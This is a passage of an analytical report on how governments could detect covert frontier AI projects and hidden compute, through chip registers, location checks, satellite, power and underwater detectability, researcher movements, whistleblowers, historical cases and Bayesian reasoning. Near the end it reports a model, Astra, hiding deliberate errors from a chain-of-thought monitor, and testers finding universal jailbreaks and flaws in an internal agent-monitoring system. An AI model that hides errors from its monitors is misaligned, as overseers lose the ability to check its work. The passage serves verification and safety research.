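Electricity records are most useful for checking a suspicion raised by other evidence. As an illustration, if images would reveal 70% of sites of a certain size and electricity records would reveal 50%, the two together would reveal 85%, because both would miss only 15% (30% × 50%). This assumes that the two methods fail independently, as they might for an ordinary building that looks unremarkable. A state that is hiding a site will try to defeat both methods, and the combined figure would then be lower.

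### Suppliers and chips

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the parts they need. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Three firms make the memory, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest patterns. These companies' sales records could show how many chips exist and who first bought them.

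Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch's data to report how many frontier AI chips can be traced through public information. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. They attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

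They treat that million as an approximate upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but the limit is loose. The worked example in the previous section needed only 100,000 chips, a tenth of the total. A missing record is also weak evidence of hiding, because chips pass through resellers, sit in warehouses or belong to companies too small for anyone to have looked up. A sales record that names an owner still does not give the chips' location. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs something like banks' "know your customer" checks to learn how China uses its compute.

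Chip tracking would replace this reconstruction with a register of each chip's location, from when it leaves the factory through testing, packaging and installation. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements, and seven of them include a register of chip locations.

A register is only as good as its entries, so some proposals add a location check. This can use the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the computer measures how long the reply takes. The distance to the chip can be no greater than:

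distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 km, or about 1,000 km if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. Delays along the way can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The check can therefore show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not which building it is in. Timing replies to several computers in different places would narrow the area.

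This method can check a single chip, so it works at sites of any size. A chip that stops replying may be in a hidden data centre, but it may also be broken, in storage or disconnected, so somebody has to go and check whether it is a false alarm. The method also depends on the secret key staying in the chip and on manufacturers building the check into their products. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features.

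### What still works as the sites get smaller

As training becomes more efficient, a search method that is good enough today may not be in two years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore study the site size at which each method stops working, which they call its breaking point.

They divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping misuse at monitored sites, tracking new chips into those sites, and finding existing undeclared sites. They expect the first two to remain feasible as the compute threshold falls, because inspectors and registers deal with chips one by one. Finding undeclared sites gets harder, because smaller buildings leave weaker traces and resemble many more ordinary buildings.

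The table gives their analysis for sites that nobody has tried to hide. They assume about 1 kW per chip, slightly less than the figure used in the previous section.

| Chips (H100-equivalents) | Power | Cooling equipment seen from above | Others with similar cooling or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Tall cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, large hospitals |
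| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hotels, supermarkets, cold stores, mid-size offices |
| 100 | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

A site with 100,000 chips is difficult to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten do not think searchers could rule out a hidden one with full confidence. Between 10,000 and 100,000 chips, searchers would find most unconcealed sites but might miss a concealed one. Below 10,000 chips, the chances of finding a site drop sharply.

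On these figures, searchers would have a good chance of finding the 130 MW cluster in the worked example. A project that started two years later would need 11,000 chips if efficiency tripled each year, or 2,800 if it rose sixfold. The first number is close to the size below which detection becomes unreliable, and the second is well below it. A project that used 1,000 chips to adapt a finished model might occupy a building that looks like a supermarket from outside.

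Other sensors add little. Seismic and acoustic instruments can detect the vibration of pumps and fans, even from underground, but they have to be close to the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but not search a whole country. Intercepting communications helps little because most of the distinctive traffic in a training run stays inside the building. Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification mechanisms, the longest of the eight proposals, lists both as ways to find hidden compute, along with satellites, power monitoring, interviews, whistleblower protection and tracking where AI researchers work.

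The study has some important gaps. It considers only what is technically possible, but national sovereignty or company secrecy may block a method that would work technically. Koopmanschap and Barten say that they did not investigate deliberate concealment thoroughly and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

#### Many small sites

If a project split the worked example's run among twenty sites of 5,000 chips, each site would be too small for satellites to detect reliably.

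Splitting a project across twenty sites gives searchers twenty chances to find something. If each site had a 10% chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that searchers would find at least one is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. More sites also require more staff, and connections between buildings that a single site would not need. The project is safer only if each small site is much harder to find than the single large one would have been. However, searchers who find one site see only 5,000 chips and may not know about the other nineteen buildings.

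A project that diverts 100,000 chips leaves a gap of 100,000 in a chip register, whether it puts them in one building or twenty. This is the main reason why progress in distributed training strengthens the case for tracking chips. The register would not cover chips sold before tracking began, so searchers would still have to find those by other means. This problem should shrink with time. If chips last about four years, as Berg and Ho assume, most of the untracked ones will eventually wear out or become obsolete.

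A register would also do little to reveal small diversions. A diversion of 1,000 chips from a worldwide stock of 20 million is one chip in 20,000, which could easily be mistaken for breakdowns and clerical errors. It would not help either if a project trained on consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

### Data centres under water

A data centre on the seabed would be hidden from satellites and have unlimited cold water for cooling. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could use one to train a frontier model in secret. It considers a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s, drawing 150 to 200 MW, which would need 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 MW each. No underwater pod has verifiably reached 2 MW.

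Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry far more electricity than this. Repairs would be harder. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many faults need a technician to clean or reconnect an optical cable, which nobody can do inside a sealed pod. Microsoft's experimental pod off Orkney had one-eighth the server failure rate of a data centre on land, but it contained no AI chips, and its sealed, dry atmosphere would not prevent the optical faults. A state could install many spares and accept long delays, but Teague and colleagues conclude that this would make sense only if concealment mattered more than cost or speed.

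They then estimated how easily others could find such a cluster once it was running. For heat, the rise in water temperature is roughly:

temperature rise = heat released per second ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of mixing)

In open coastal water, the current usually carries the heat away fast enough to keep the temperature rise below natural variation, which is about 0.3 to 0.5 °C even in the calmer ocean basins. In still water, such as a lake, a 150 MW cluster could warm the surface by about 0.7 °C, and by 2.4 °C in summer, when the warm upper layer mixes less with the water below. Infrared satellites would therefore be useful only where the water is shallow or calm.

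Sound travels better, and a floating sensor might hear the transformers' hum, at 100 or 120 hertz, from 5 to 20 km away. The sensor would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial sea, which extends 22 km from the coast. False alarms are a serious problem because ships, pumping stations and wind farms hum at similar frequencies. Teague and colleagues estimate that one offshore wind turbine may be louder than the whole cluster. Confirming a suspected detection would probably require sending an underwater vehicle with sonar, and the other state might detect the vehicle.

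The best time to look for an undersea data centre is during construction. Few shipyards can make suitable pressure vessels, and only about 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, perhaps 20 to 30 of them suited to heavy power cables. Radar satellites can follow these ships at night and through cloud. Frequent repairs would also bring ships back to the same spot. But if a state finished the work before anyone was watching, or passed it off as an ordinary cable project, searchers would have much less evidence.

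Teague and colleagues think that a state is more likely to hide a data centre underground or in an ordinary industrial building than underwater, because staff can repair it there and equipment can arrive in ordinary lorries. This is plausible, but they calculated detectability only for an underwater site.

### The Beijing Military City conjecture

The Financial Times reported that China was building a military complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon. In *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program*, Joseph Webster, a senior fellow at the Atlantic Council think tank, conjectures that the complex could conceal an underground data centre for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at about the human level. He was giving his personal opinion.

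He argues that a military complex would explain heavy security, that the site has plenty of room and signs of underground construction, and that a nearby lake could cool the chips and partly mask their heat. He adds that training works better on one large campus than on several distant ones, because the chips constantly exchange data.

A wartime command centre is a simpler explanation for the security and the digging than a data centre, and fits them at least as well. Taiwan News reports that US intelligence officials believe the holes in the images will hold bunkers to protect Chinese leaders in a war. A former US intelligence official expects the complex to replace China's Cold War command centre in the Western Hills, according to Global Construction Review's *China building doomsday fortress 10 times bigger than Pentagon*. A former imagery analyst for the US government called the underground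 facilities themselves only "possible" and said a fuller assessment would need more data. Webster accepts that the site is probably a command centre and proposes that it may also be a data centre.

The size of the site is very weak evidence. At the density Koopmanschap and Barten use, a building for 100,000 chips would cover about 0.3% of the site, so many military bases have enough room. Webster compares the complex with a 92-acre Meta campus in Louisiana, but the 92 acres may be floor space, since the Federation of American Scientists says the planned campus would cover almost as much land as Manhattan.

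The lake could count against the idea, because Teague and colleagues' calculation suggests that still water warms enough for satellites to notice. How much this lake would warm depends on its size and depth. As Webster says, training on one campus is more efficient, but a state that cared most about secrecy might give up some efficiency to spread its chips across several sites.

Webster looked for public evidence of large-scale AI computing at the complex and found none. He describes his review as preliminary and non-specialist, so it does not rule out a data centre. He adds that the Chinese leadership would hide the evidence if it had such a programme. That is true, but it means only that the lack of evidence is compatible with his conjecture, not that it supports it.

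Evidence of a motive is also thin. Webster (2025) wrote in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* that there was "little public evidence" that the Chinese state saw an AGI breakthrough as a serious medium-term threat. He noted that China was building fewer AI data centres than the United States and that many were reportedly unused.

The conjecture is possible, but no evidence supports it. A specialist could test it further by looking for signs of unusual power use and cooling. To run a cluster like the one in the worked example, the complex would need a large electrical supply or its own power station, and a way to release the heat. A new substation far larger than a command centre needs, or large cooling equipment, would make the conjecture much more likely.

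### What a data centre reveals about its models

If a search finds an undeclared data centre, images of the foundations taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. Analysts can then estimate how much computation the site could do, but they can't tell what it has been used for.

The Huawei site at Horinger has the capacity of about 81,000 H100s. If its chips behaved like H100s in every way, it could complete the worked example's training run in about 180 days. The building would look the same from above if the chips were instead used to answer customers' questions with models trained elsewhere. Outsiders often cannot tell whose models are running either, because cloud companies rent out their chips and, as Epoch AI notes, keep many of the arrangements secret.

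The size of a site is even weaker evidence of whether a model there has crossed a capability threshold. A large training run can produce a model that is poor at cyberattack, while a project that adapts a strong existing model might need little more than 1% of the capacity at Horinger, and counting cooling fans would not reveal it. An investigator would need access to the site and its records, or the help of someone who worked there, to find out what the chips were doing.

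## Reading signs from people, publications and events, and weighing them together

A project too small to find from the air still needs people who know how to train or adapt a model. Those people may stop publishing or change employers, somebody has to buy equipment for them, and one of them may eventually tell someone about the project. If they succeed, their model may also do something that no known system could have done.

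All of these signs have ordinary causes too. A sign is good evidence only if it appears much more often when a secret project exists than when none does.

### Signs that people leave

Researchers who join a secret project usually have to stop publishing. A searcher can list the people who regularly publish on a subject, such as training very large models, and look for those who fall silent. One researcher's silence is weak evidence of a secret project. If papers come at random, someone who averages two a year will publish nothing in about 13.5% of years (e^−2, from the Poisson distribution). A searcher who followed 1,000 such people would find about 135 of them silent each year, even if there were no secret project.

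It is more informative when a whole group stops publishing than when one researcher does. If ten of twelve close colleagues publish nothing in the same year, the odds against this being chance are about ten million to one, assuming they act independently. Colleagues often don't. For example, one company may have hired all ten and told them to keep their work confidential.

Researchers' next employers help to distinguish ordinary commercial secrecy from a possible classified project. Those who move to a known AI company are probably doing commercial work that is kept secret. It is harder to explain why a group would leave good jobs for the same government contractor, or name no new employer. The field is small enough for an intelligence agency to follow. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of experts could contribute to frontier AI development, chip design or chip manufacture.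 *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) puts the number of relevant AI researchers in the thousands or tens of thousands. Scher also expects AI systems to do a growing share of research. A project would then need fewer of these people, and their movements would reveal less.

Purchases and job advertisements can also reveal a project. Scher and Thiergart suggest tracking a project's spending on chips, other data centre components and raw materials, and Scher adds chip rentals and hiring. Outsiders without access to bank records can still read public tenders and job advertisements. An advertisement for an engineer who has trained new models on thousands of chips suggests that an agency is training its own, since an agency that only runs finished models has little use for that experience. Advertisements for other engineers with security clearances are weak evidence, because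 agencies also need them to run finished models. Eight companies have agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks.

An insider can reveal what no other sign does, including what the model can do. The more people know about a project, the likelier it is that one will talk. If each of *N* people has an independent chance *q* of exposing the project in any year, the chance that at least one does so within *t* years is:

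1 − (1 − *q*)^(*N* × *t*)

If each person has a one in a thousand chance of exposing a project in a given year (*q*), a project of 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure within a year, and a team of 50 has about a 5% chance. Nobody knows the value of *q*. It depends on how loyal or frightened people are, and on how much each person knows. Someone who works on one component may not realise that there is anything to expose.

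Human sources can also be wrong or dishonest. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a defector known as Curveball falsely claimed that the country had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. American officials used his account in their public case for war.

The last kind of sign is an event that known systems do not explain, such as an unusually fast cyberattack or a sudden scientific result. The attack on Hugging Face was partly the work of a model that outsiders had never heard of. But before treating an event as evidence of a hidden model, a searcher has to rule out skilled people and a public model with better tools, which is difficult when the victim sees only the damage.

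### Eight ways to find a covert project

Scher, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in Berkeley, published the paper in June 2026. It examines how governments could check that others were obeying an international ban on some kinds of AI research, and lists 28 mechanisms, eight of them aimed at covert projects. The table gives the eight in Scher's order of priority.

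| Mechanism | What it would involve | Precedent or known limit |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | Secure and anonymous channels, rewards, asylum for the person and their family | A US financial regulator has paid over $2 billion since 2010 |
| Intelligence on known high-risk targets | Intercepted communications, financial records, human sources | Standard work for intelligence agencies |
| Intelligence to identify unknown targets | Finding people and organisations likely to take part | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studies open scientific literature |
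| Interviews with researchers and officials | Questions about work done since the ban began | Chemical weapons inspectors have the right to interview staff |
| International search warrants and inspections | Searches of buildings, files and computers | States can demand short-notice chemical weapons inspections, but none has done so |
| Leadership emphasis on compliance | Leaders declare that taking part is a serious offence, even under orders | A CIA director told staff in 1973 to report activities outside the agency's charter |
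| Polygraphs and lie detection | Extra screening of researchers and officials | Scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening |
| Sting operations | Investigators pose as recruiters or chip buyers | Police use them in drug, terrorism and weapons cases |

Scher ranked the mechanisms by informally weighing their benefits against their drawbacks. The drawbacks include loss of privacy, the research still needed and the difficulty of implementation. The main benefit is effectiveness against three kinds of violator: secret state projects, established AI companies, and academics or small groups. Scher did not score the mechanisms or measure how many projects each would find, so the ranking does not show how much better the first is than the fourth. Scher acknowledges that one of the eight, leadership emphasis, discourages secret projects but does not detect them.

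The conclusion is that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the most effective ways to detect covert projects. This is plausible because both can work even when there is no large building to look for. Scher cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and no known method could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to detect, and a project will often need them because many ideas that work on a small scale fail on a large one.

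The ranking also assumes a ban. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the draft treaty on which Scher builds, expects some insiders to report secret work because they fear its results. Insiders could have the same fear without a treaty, but today the classified programme they report might be lawful, and reporting it might be illegal. A state could also block or alter their messages, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns.

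A ban would make the other signs clearer too. Scher guesses that it would cut frontier AI research effort to 1–10% of its previous level, which would leave far fewer innocent reasons to hire a training team or rent thousands of chips. Without a ban, searchers have to pick out a secret project from a large and growing industry.

Watching researchers can do harm even when it works. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the mechanisms to carry out political repression or suppress legitimate research, and considers whistleblowing one of the least invasive mechanisms.

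### Which signs exposed earlier secrets

#### Missing papers

The best-known inference from missing publications came from Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist who in 1940 had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak that uranium atoms sometimes split on their own. According to *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025), papers on atomic research disappeared from scientific journals from the end of 1940. Flerov noticed that American journals had no new papers on nuclear physics and concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb in The New York Review of Books, confirms that Flerov was right.

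Flerov could draw that conclusion from the silence because physicists had published freely until then. In 1939 Peierls published a method for calculating how much material a chain reaction needs, and two Soviet physicists later used it to estimate that a bomb would take about 10 kilograms. A similar silence would be weaker evidence in AI today, because companies already withhold many of their methods for commercial reasons.

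Flerov's letter may have had no effect. Nuclear Museum's *Georgy Flerov*, a short biography, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and by then Moscow had better evidence. In October 1941 a Soviet spy had passed on the Maud Report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible. Soviet officials did nothing with it at first, Holloway says in Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), because the German army was approaching Moscow and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected the report was disinformation. Then information about German work on a bomb arrived by a different route, and on 28 September 1942 Stalin signed an order to resume research.

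The missing papers were evidence that the Americans were hiding research, but not that they were close to a bomb. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first reactor only in December 1942, eight months after Flerov's letter. The information about Germany was even easier to misread, because German scientists were doing nuclear research but their government had essentially decided not to build a bomb.

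#### A remark by an official

In public-key cryptography, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the holder of a matching private key can read it. James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, described the principle in January 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two researchers in the United States, published the idea in 1976 without knowing about the British work. GCHQ disclosed its discovery in December 1997.

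Diffie had found out much earlier. Campbell's *Going to war over prime numbers* (1999) reports that in the early 1980s he heard that Bobby Inman, a director of the NSA, had claimed his agency discovered public-key methods first. Nobody has ever substantiated the claim, but it alerted Diffie to a possible earlier discovery made in secret. He then met Ellis in a Cheltenham pub and suddenly asked him how he had come to invent the method, but Ellis refused to discuss it. This account comes from Bomgardner's *Non-Secret Encryption*, a history published by the NSA, which bases it on a classified memo that Ellis wrote in September 1982. Diffie could not prove that Ellis was the inventor, and GCHQ did not confirm it until 15 years later.

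GCHQ was alone in knowing about public-key cryptography for only about six years, but it kept its earlier discovery secret for almost 28. Outsiders had little to notice. By his own account, Ellis needed only a few minutes to prove the idea possible, and the discovery took no special equipment or large staff. GCHQ also made little use of it. Malcolm Williamson, who developed another version in 1974, later wrote that he doubted the whole theory and needed help from someone who knew more number theory. Campbell argues that secrecy cut him off from the people who could have helped. A secret AI project might likewise have a dangerous ability without recognising or using it, and outsiders would then see no unusual events.

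The exact British dates deserve some caution because GCHQ released its papers as web pages and would not provide the originals. The historian Judith Field called this "thoroughly unsatisfactory". Diffie nevertheless accepted the claim of parallel invention.

#### An unexplained design

In 1977 the United States adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a method for encrypting commercial data that IBM had designed with technical advice from the NSA. IBM published the whole algorithm but did not explain some of its design choices. Many people suspected the designers had left a "trap door", a hidden weakness that would let someone read the messages.

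The designers were hiding a strength. By 1974 the IBM team knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack many ciphers. The attacker has the target encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then follows how the difference changes through each round of the cipher. The secret key affects both messages, but its effect cancels out when the attacker compares them at the start of a round. Some differences lead to others more often than they would by chance, and these patterns help reveal the key.

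The IBM team designed DES to resist differential cryptanalysis and, after discussions with the NSA, kept the technique secret so that other countries wouldn't learn it. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained this 20 years later in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994). He had an interest in defending the design, but anyone can use the published algorithm to check how well it resists the attack.

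Sean Murphy, an outside researcher, independently found the technique and published it in 1990, 16 years after IBM knew of it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, also outsiders, soon followed with several papers. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* describes how they broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a PC. The full standard has 16 rounds, and their attack on it needs far too many chosen messages to be practical. The designers did know something that the people who suspected a trap door did not, but it was differential cryptanalysis rather than a trap door.

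#### Defectors and inspectors

The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s. It appeared to be a civilian pharmaceutical organisation, but it developed biological weapons that the country had promised by treaty not to make. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that belonged to the wider Soviet weapons programme, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and experts abroad disagreed for years about whether to believe them. Western governments learned the scale of Biopreparat only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992.

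Biopreparat employed tens of thousands of people. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it in any year, someone would almost certainly have done so within its first year at that size. The secret lasted about 15 years, so the true chance must have been far lower. A large staff therefore does not guarantee a leak, especially in a police state where most employees know only their own part of the work.

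Iraq worked secretly on enriching uranium for a bomb during the 1980s, while IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared nuclear sites and found no diversion of the material there. They were checking the wrong thing, like a researcher who tests only the public version of a model. Iraq's purchases provided a clue in March 1990, when British customs officers at Heathrow seized components suitable for nuclear detonators after a sting operation. The size of the programme became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War, when a defector described the enrichment work and inspectors with much wider powers found equipment and documents.

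| Secret | Known to insiders by | How it came out | Approximate time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allied atomic research | 1940 | Spies told Moscow in 1941; Flerov inferred it by 1942; the public learned in 1945 | 5 years from the public |
| Public-key cryptography | 1970 (practical method by 1973) | Diffie and Hellman published in 1976; GCHQ disclosed in 1997 | 6 years for the idea, almost 28 for GCHQ's role |
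| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 | Murphy published in 1990; Coppersmith gave IBM's account in 1994 | 16 years for the method |
| Biopreparat | Early 1970s | Defector in 1989; Russian admission in 1992 | 15 years from Western governments |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Early 1980s | Defector and inspections in 1991 | 10 years |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A few people with a few chips can invent a better training method, much as three mathematicians at GCHQ invented public-key cryptography. But training a large model from scratch is an industrial project, like building the bomb, and a secret project is easier to notice at that scale. Holloway calculates that the Soviet bomb project had about 1,000 people, or fewer, in early 1945. By 1951, according to official figures, it had more than 600,000, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction.

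AI's main ingredients are more ordinary than those of nuclear weapons. A country has few reasons to suddenly mine large amounts of uranium, whereas thousands of companies buy AI chips. A nuclear test also leaves physical evidence. The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, and within days American aircraft had collected radioactive debris from it. An AI model, however, can cross a capability threshold in a sealed test without any effect that an outsider could detect.

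The long periods of secrecy may not apply to AI either. GCHQ's exclusive knowledge ended when outsiders published the same idea, and public AI models are improving quickly. A government could keep a crossing secret for 20 years, but the public might have equally capable models for most of that time.

The table is also a biased sample, because a secret has to come out before anyone can list it. An estimate of how often secret projects are discovered, based on these five cases, would be 100%. Including projects that remain hidden would lengthen the average time. Historians also write less about minor secrets that leaked within a month, which probably biases the sample the other way.

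The table also omits suspected projects that did not exist, such as the Iraqi biological laboratories of 2003. Working out how often a method raises a false alarm requires such cases. History therefore shows which signs can work, but not the rates needed to calculate how likely a secret project is.

### Combining the signs

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change a probability. The following example uses invented numbers.

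Suppose that before looking at any evidence, an outsider thinks there is a 5% chance that a certain government has a secret frontier project. This is the prior. The outsider has three methods, such as tracking researchers, examining purchases and talking to human sources. Each detects half of real projects and raises a false alarm in 10% of cases where no project exists. The methods are independent, so if one fails, the others are no more likely to fail.

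Now imagine 1,000 situations like this one. A project exists in 50 of them and does not exist in the other 950. If the outsider uses just one method, it will raise an alarm in 25 of the 50 (half) and in 95 of the 950 (10%). Of the 120 alarms, 25 are real:

25 ÷ (25 + 95) ≈ 21%

A project is four times as likely after the alarm as before it, but the alarm is still probably false. Real projects are so rare in the example that false alarms outnumber true ones by almost four to one.

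If the outsider uses all three methods and none raises an alarm, the calculation starts from the same 50 and 950 situations. Each method misses half of the real projects, so all three miss one in eight, or 6.25 of the 50. Each stays silent in 90% of the situations without a project, so all three do so in 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9%, or about 692.6 of the 950:

6.25 ÷ (6.25 + 692.6) ≈ 0.9%

This is reassuring only if every project could in principle be found. Suppose instead that 30% of real projects are invisible to all three methods, perhaps because a small team is adapting a finished model on equipment it already owns. Of the 50 projects, 15 are then invisible and never raise an alarm. The methods together miss one in eight of the other 35, or about 4.4, which makes 19.4 missed projects in all:

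19.4 ÷ (19.4 + 692.6) ≈ 2.7%

Silence now cuts the probability only by about half, and more than three-quarters of what remains comes from the invisible projects. (If a false alarm could happen by coincidence where there was an invisible project, the remaining probability would be 2.2%.) Better versions of the same methods would not help much, because even if they found every visible project and never raised a false alarm, silence would leave a 1.6% chance. To go lower, the outsider would need a different kind of method that could detect some invisible projects.

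The next table returns to the simpler case, without invisible projects, and shows how the answer depends on the prior and on how many of the three methods raise an alarm.

| Alarms from three methods | Prior of 1% | Prior of 5% | Prior of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.9% | 4% |
| One | 1.5% | 7.5% | 28% |
| Two | 12% | 42% | 78% |
| Three | 56% | 87% | 97% |

One alarm alone would raise a 5% prior to 21%, but here the other two methods found nothing, so the probability is only 7.5%. Someone who reports only the alarm will make the probability seem almost three times as high as it is.

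Two people can also reasonably disagree about the same evidence. After two alarms, someone who initially gave a project a 1% chance of existing still thinks it unlikely, while someone who started at 20% thinks it probable. Historical cases can't show which starting estimate is right, because they are a biased sample.

The assumption of independence matters most when there are several alarms. Suppose a newspaper reports a secret project, an analyst then notices unusual purchases, and a former official says the rumours are true. If all three got the idea from the same leaked document, the outsider has one alarm instead of three, and the probability is 21% instead of 87%. Before counting a new sign, an outsider should find out where it came from. The second report to reach Moscow in 1942 was valuable partly because it came by a different route.

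Different methods can also miss a project for the same reason, as when a state hides a data centre from both satellites and electricity records. A government that keeps its researchers from publishing will probably also restrict what they say and hide what it buys for them, so a lack of signs from all three methods is weaker evidence than the example suggests.

Outsiders could get better estimates by testing the methods on cases where the answer is known. For example, they could check whether job advertisements and tenders from before May 2026 would have revealed the Pentagon's plan to put eight companies' AI on classified networks. They could then run the same search on organisations known to have no such plans and count the false alarms. The results would apply only to projects that governments eventually disclose, which may be easier to detect than the rest.

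### From "a project exists" to "it has crossed a threshold"

The chance that a secret model has crossed a threshold is the chance that the project exists multiplied by the chance that such a project would have crossed it. If the project has a 21% chance of existing after one alarm, and one such project in five would have crossed the threshold, the chance of a hidden crossing is about 4%.

Evidence that a project exists may be of little use in judging its progress. In the late 1940s the Americans had very little information about the Soviet bomb project's progress, and their estimates of when it would succeed differed widely, according to Holloway (1996). Similarly, an outsider who learns that a government has hired 200 AI researchers should be more confident that it has a project, but would still know little about what its model can do.

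If a project has used as much computing power as the developer of a model known to have crossed the threshold, and has staff of similar skill, it is somewhat more likely to have crossed the threshold too. But a failed training run can use as much computing power as a successful one.

An insider's account is better evidence if experts can check it. The Maud Report contained technical reasoning, and in late 1942 Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, concluded from it that a bomb was more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. His colleagues later checked everything in the spy Klaus Fuchs's description of the American plutonium bomb because they could not be sure it was reliable. For a secret AI model, the useful details would be which tests its developers ran, what tools the model had, how many attempts it made and what it scored.

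Suppose an insider supplies such a record, and the record is ten times as likely to appear if the model has crossed the threshold as if it has not. The 4% probability then rises to about 30%. A second insider with separate access to the tests could raise it much further, but someone who had only heard about the results from the first insider would add almost nothing.

A direct test of the model would be stronger evidence than a copied score, but it requires access. As Scher points out, outside evaluation cannot work when development is entirely secret.

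The remaining evidence is what the model does in the world. A successful attack on a well-defended system would show that someone had the ability to carry it out, but that might be a team of skilled people. To show that a model had reached OpenAI's Critical level, for example, investigators would have to rule out human help with the attack. They would need the records of the model's work or a chance to watch it build another attack.

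## Deciding what must be disclosed and what can stay secret

The people who built or tested a hidden model own the test records that would show whether it has crossed a threshold, so somebody has to decide what they must release. Partial disclosure is usually possible because a crossing involves many separate facts, and some that would help a safety researcher would be of little use to an attacker.

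### What safety researchers lose

A stronger model can fail in ways that weaker ones do not. For example, Astra could hide deliberate errors from a chain-of-thought monitor that had worked well on its predecessor. If OpenAI had kept Astra secret, researchers might have kept trusting such monitors, and other companies with equally strong models might have depended on them.

Researchers also lose the chance to test safeguards on the strongest systems. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe what such tests can find in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government testers access to unpublished versions of their filters, and the testers found universal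 jailbreaks, prompts that get past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. None of these tests required publication, so a developer can avoid part of the loss by giving a few good testers access, but most researchers can only study what is public. Stix and colleagues note that the research community understands systems used only inside companies least of all.

Keeping models secret also makes forecasts less accurate. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026 and estimated that the company was improving its models at nearly twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own benchmark index because it included models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

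The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the uncertainty, but the unreleased models also affected how people interpreted the trend. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could believe there was a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos, and no change in the underlying rate. He says that reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are included.

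### How much a year of concealment hides

Time is the loss that is easiest to put a number on. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. If that length doubles every *d* months, the change over *m* months is:

2^(*m* ÷ *d*)

If the length of tasks that AI models can do doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. After a year of concealment, researchers who last saw a model that could do four-hour tasks would still be planning for that model, while the hidden one could do 32-hour tasks.

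The four-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which gives the earlier doubling time as seven months. METR (2026) puts the doubling time since 2019 at 196 days. At that rate, a year of secrecy would conceal an increase by a factor of about 3.6.

The calculation assumes that the secret model keeps improving at the general rate and that outsiders see no progress anywhere. If public models are improving too, only the secret model's lead is hidden. A three-month lead would correspond to a factor of about 1.7.

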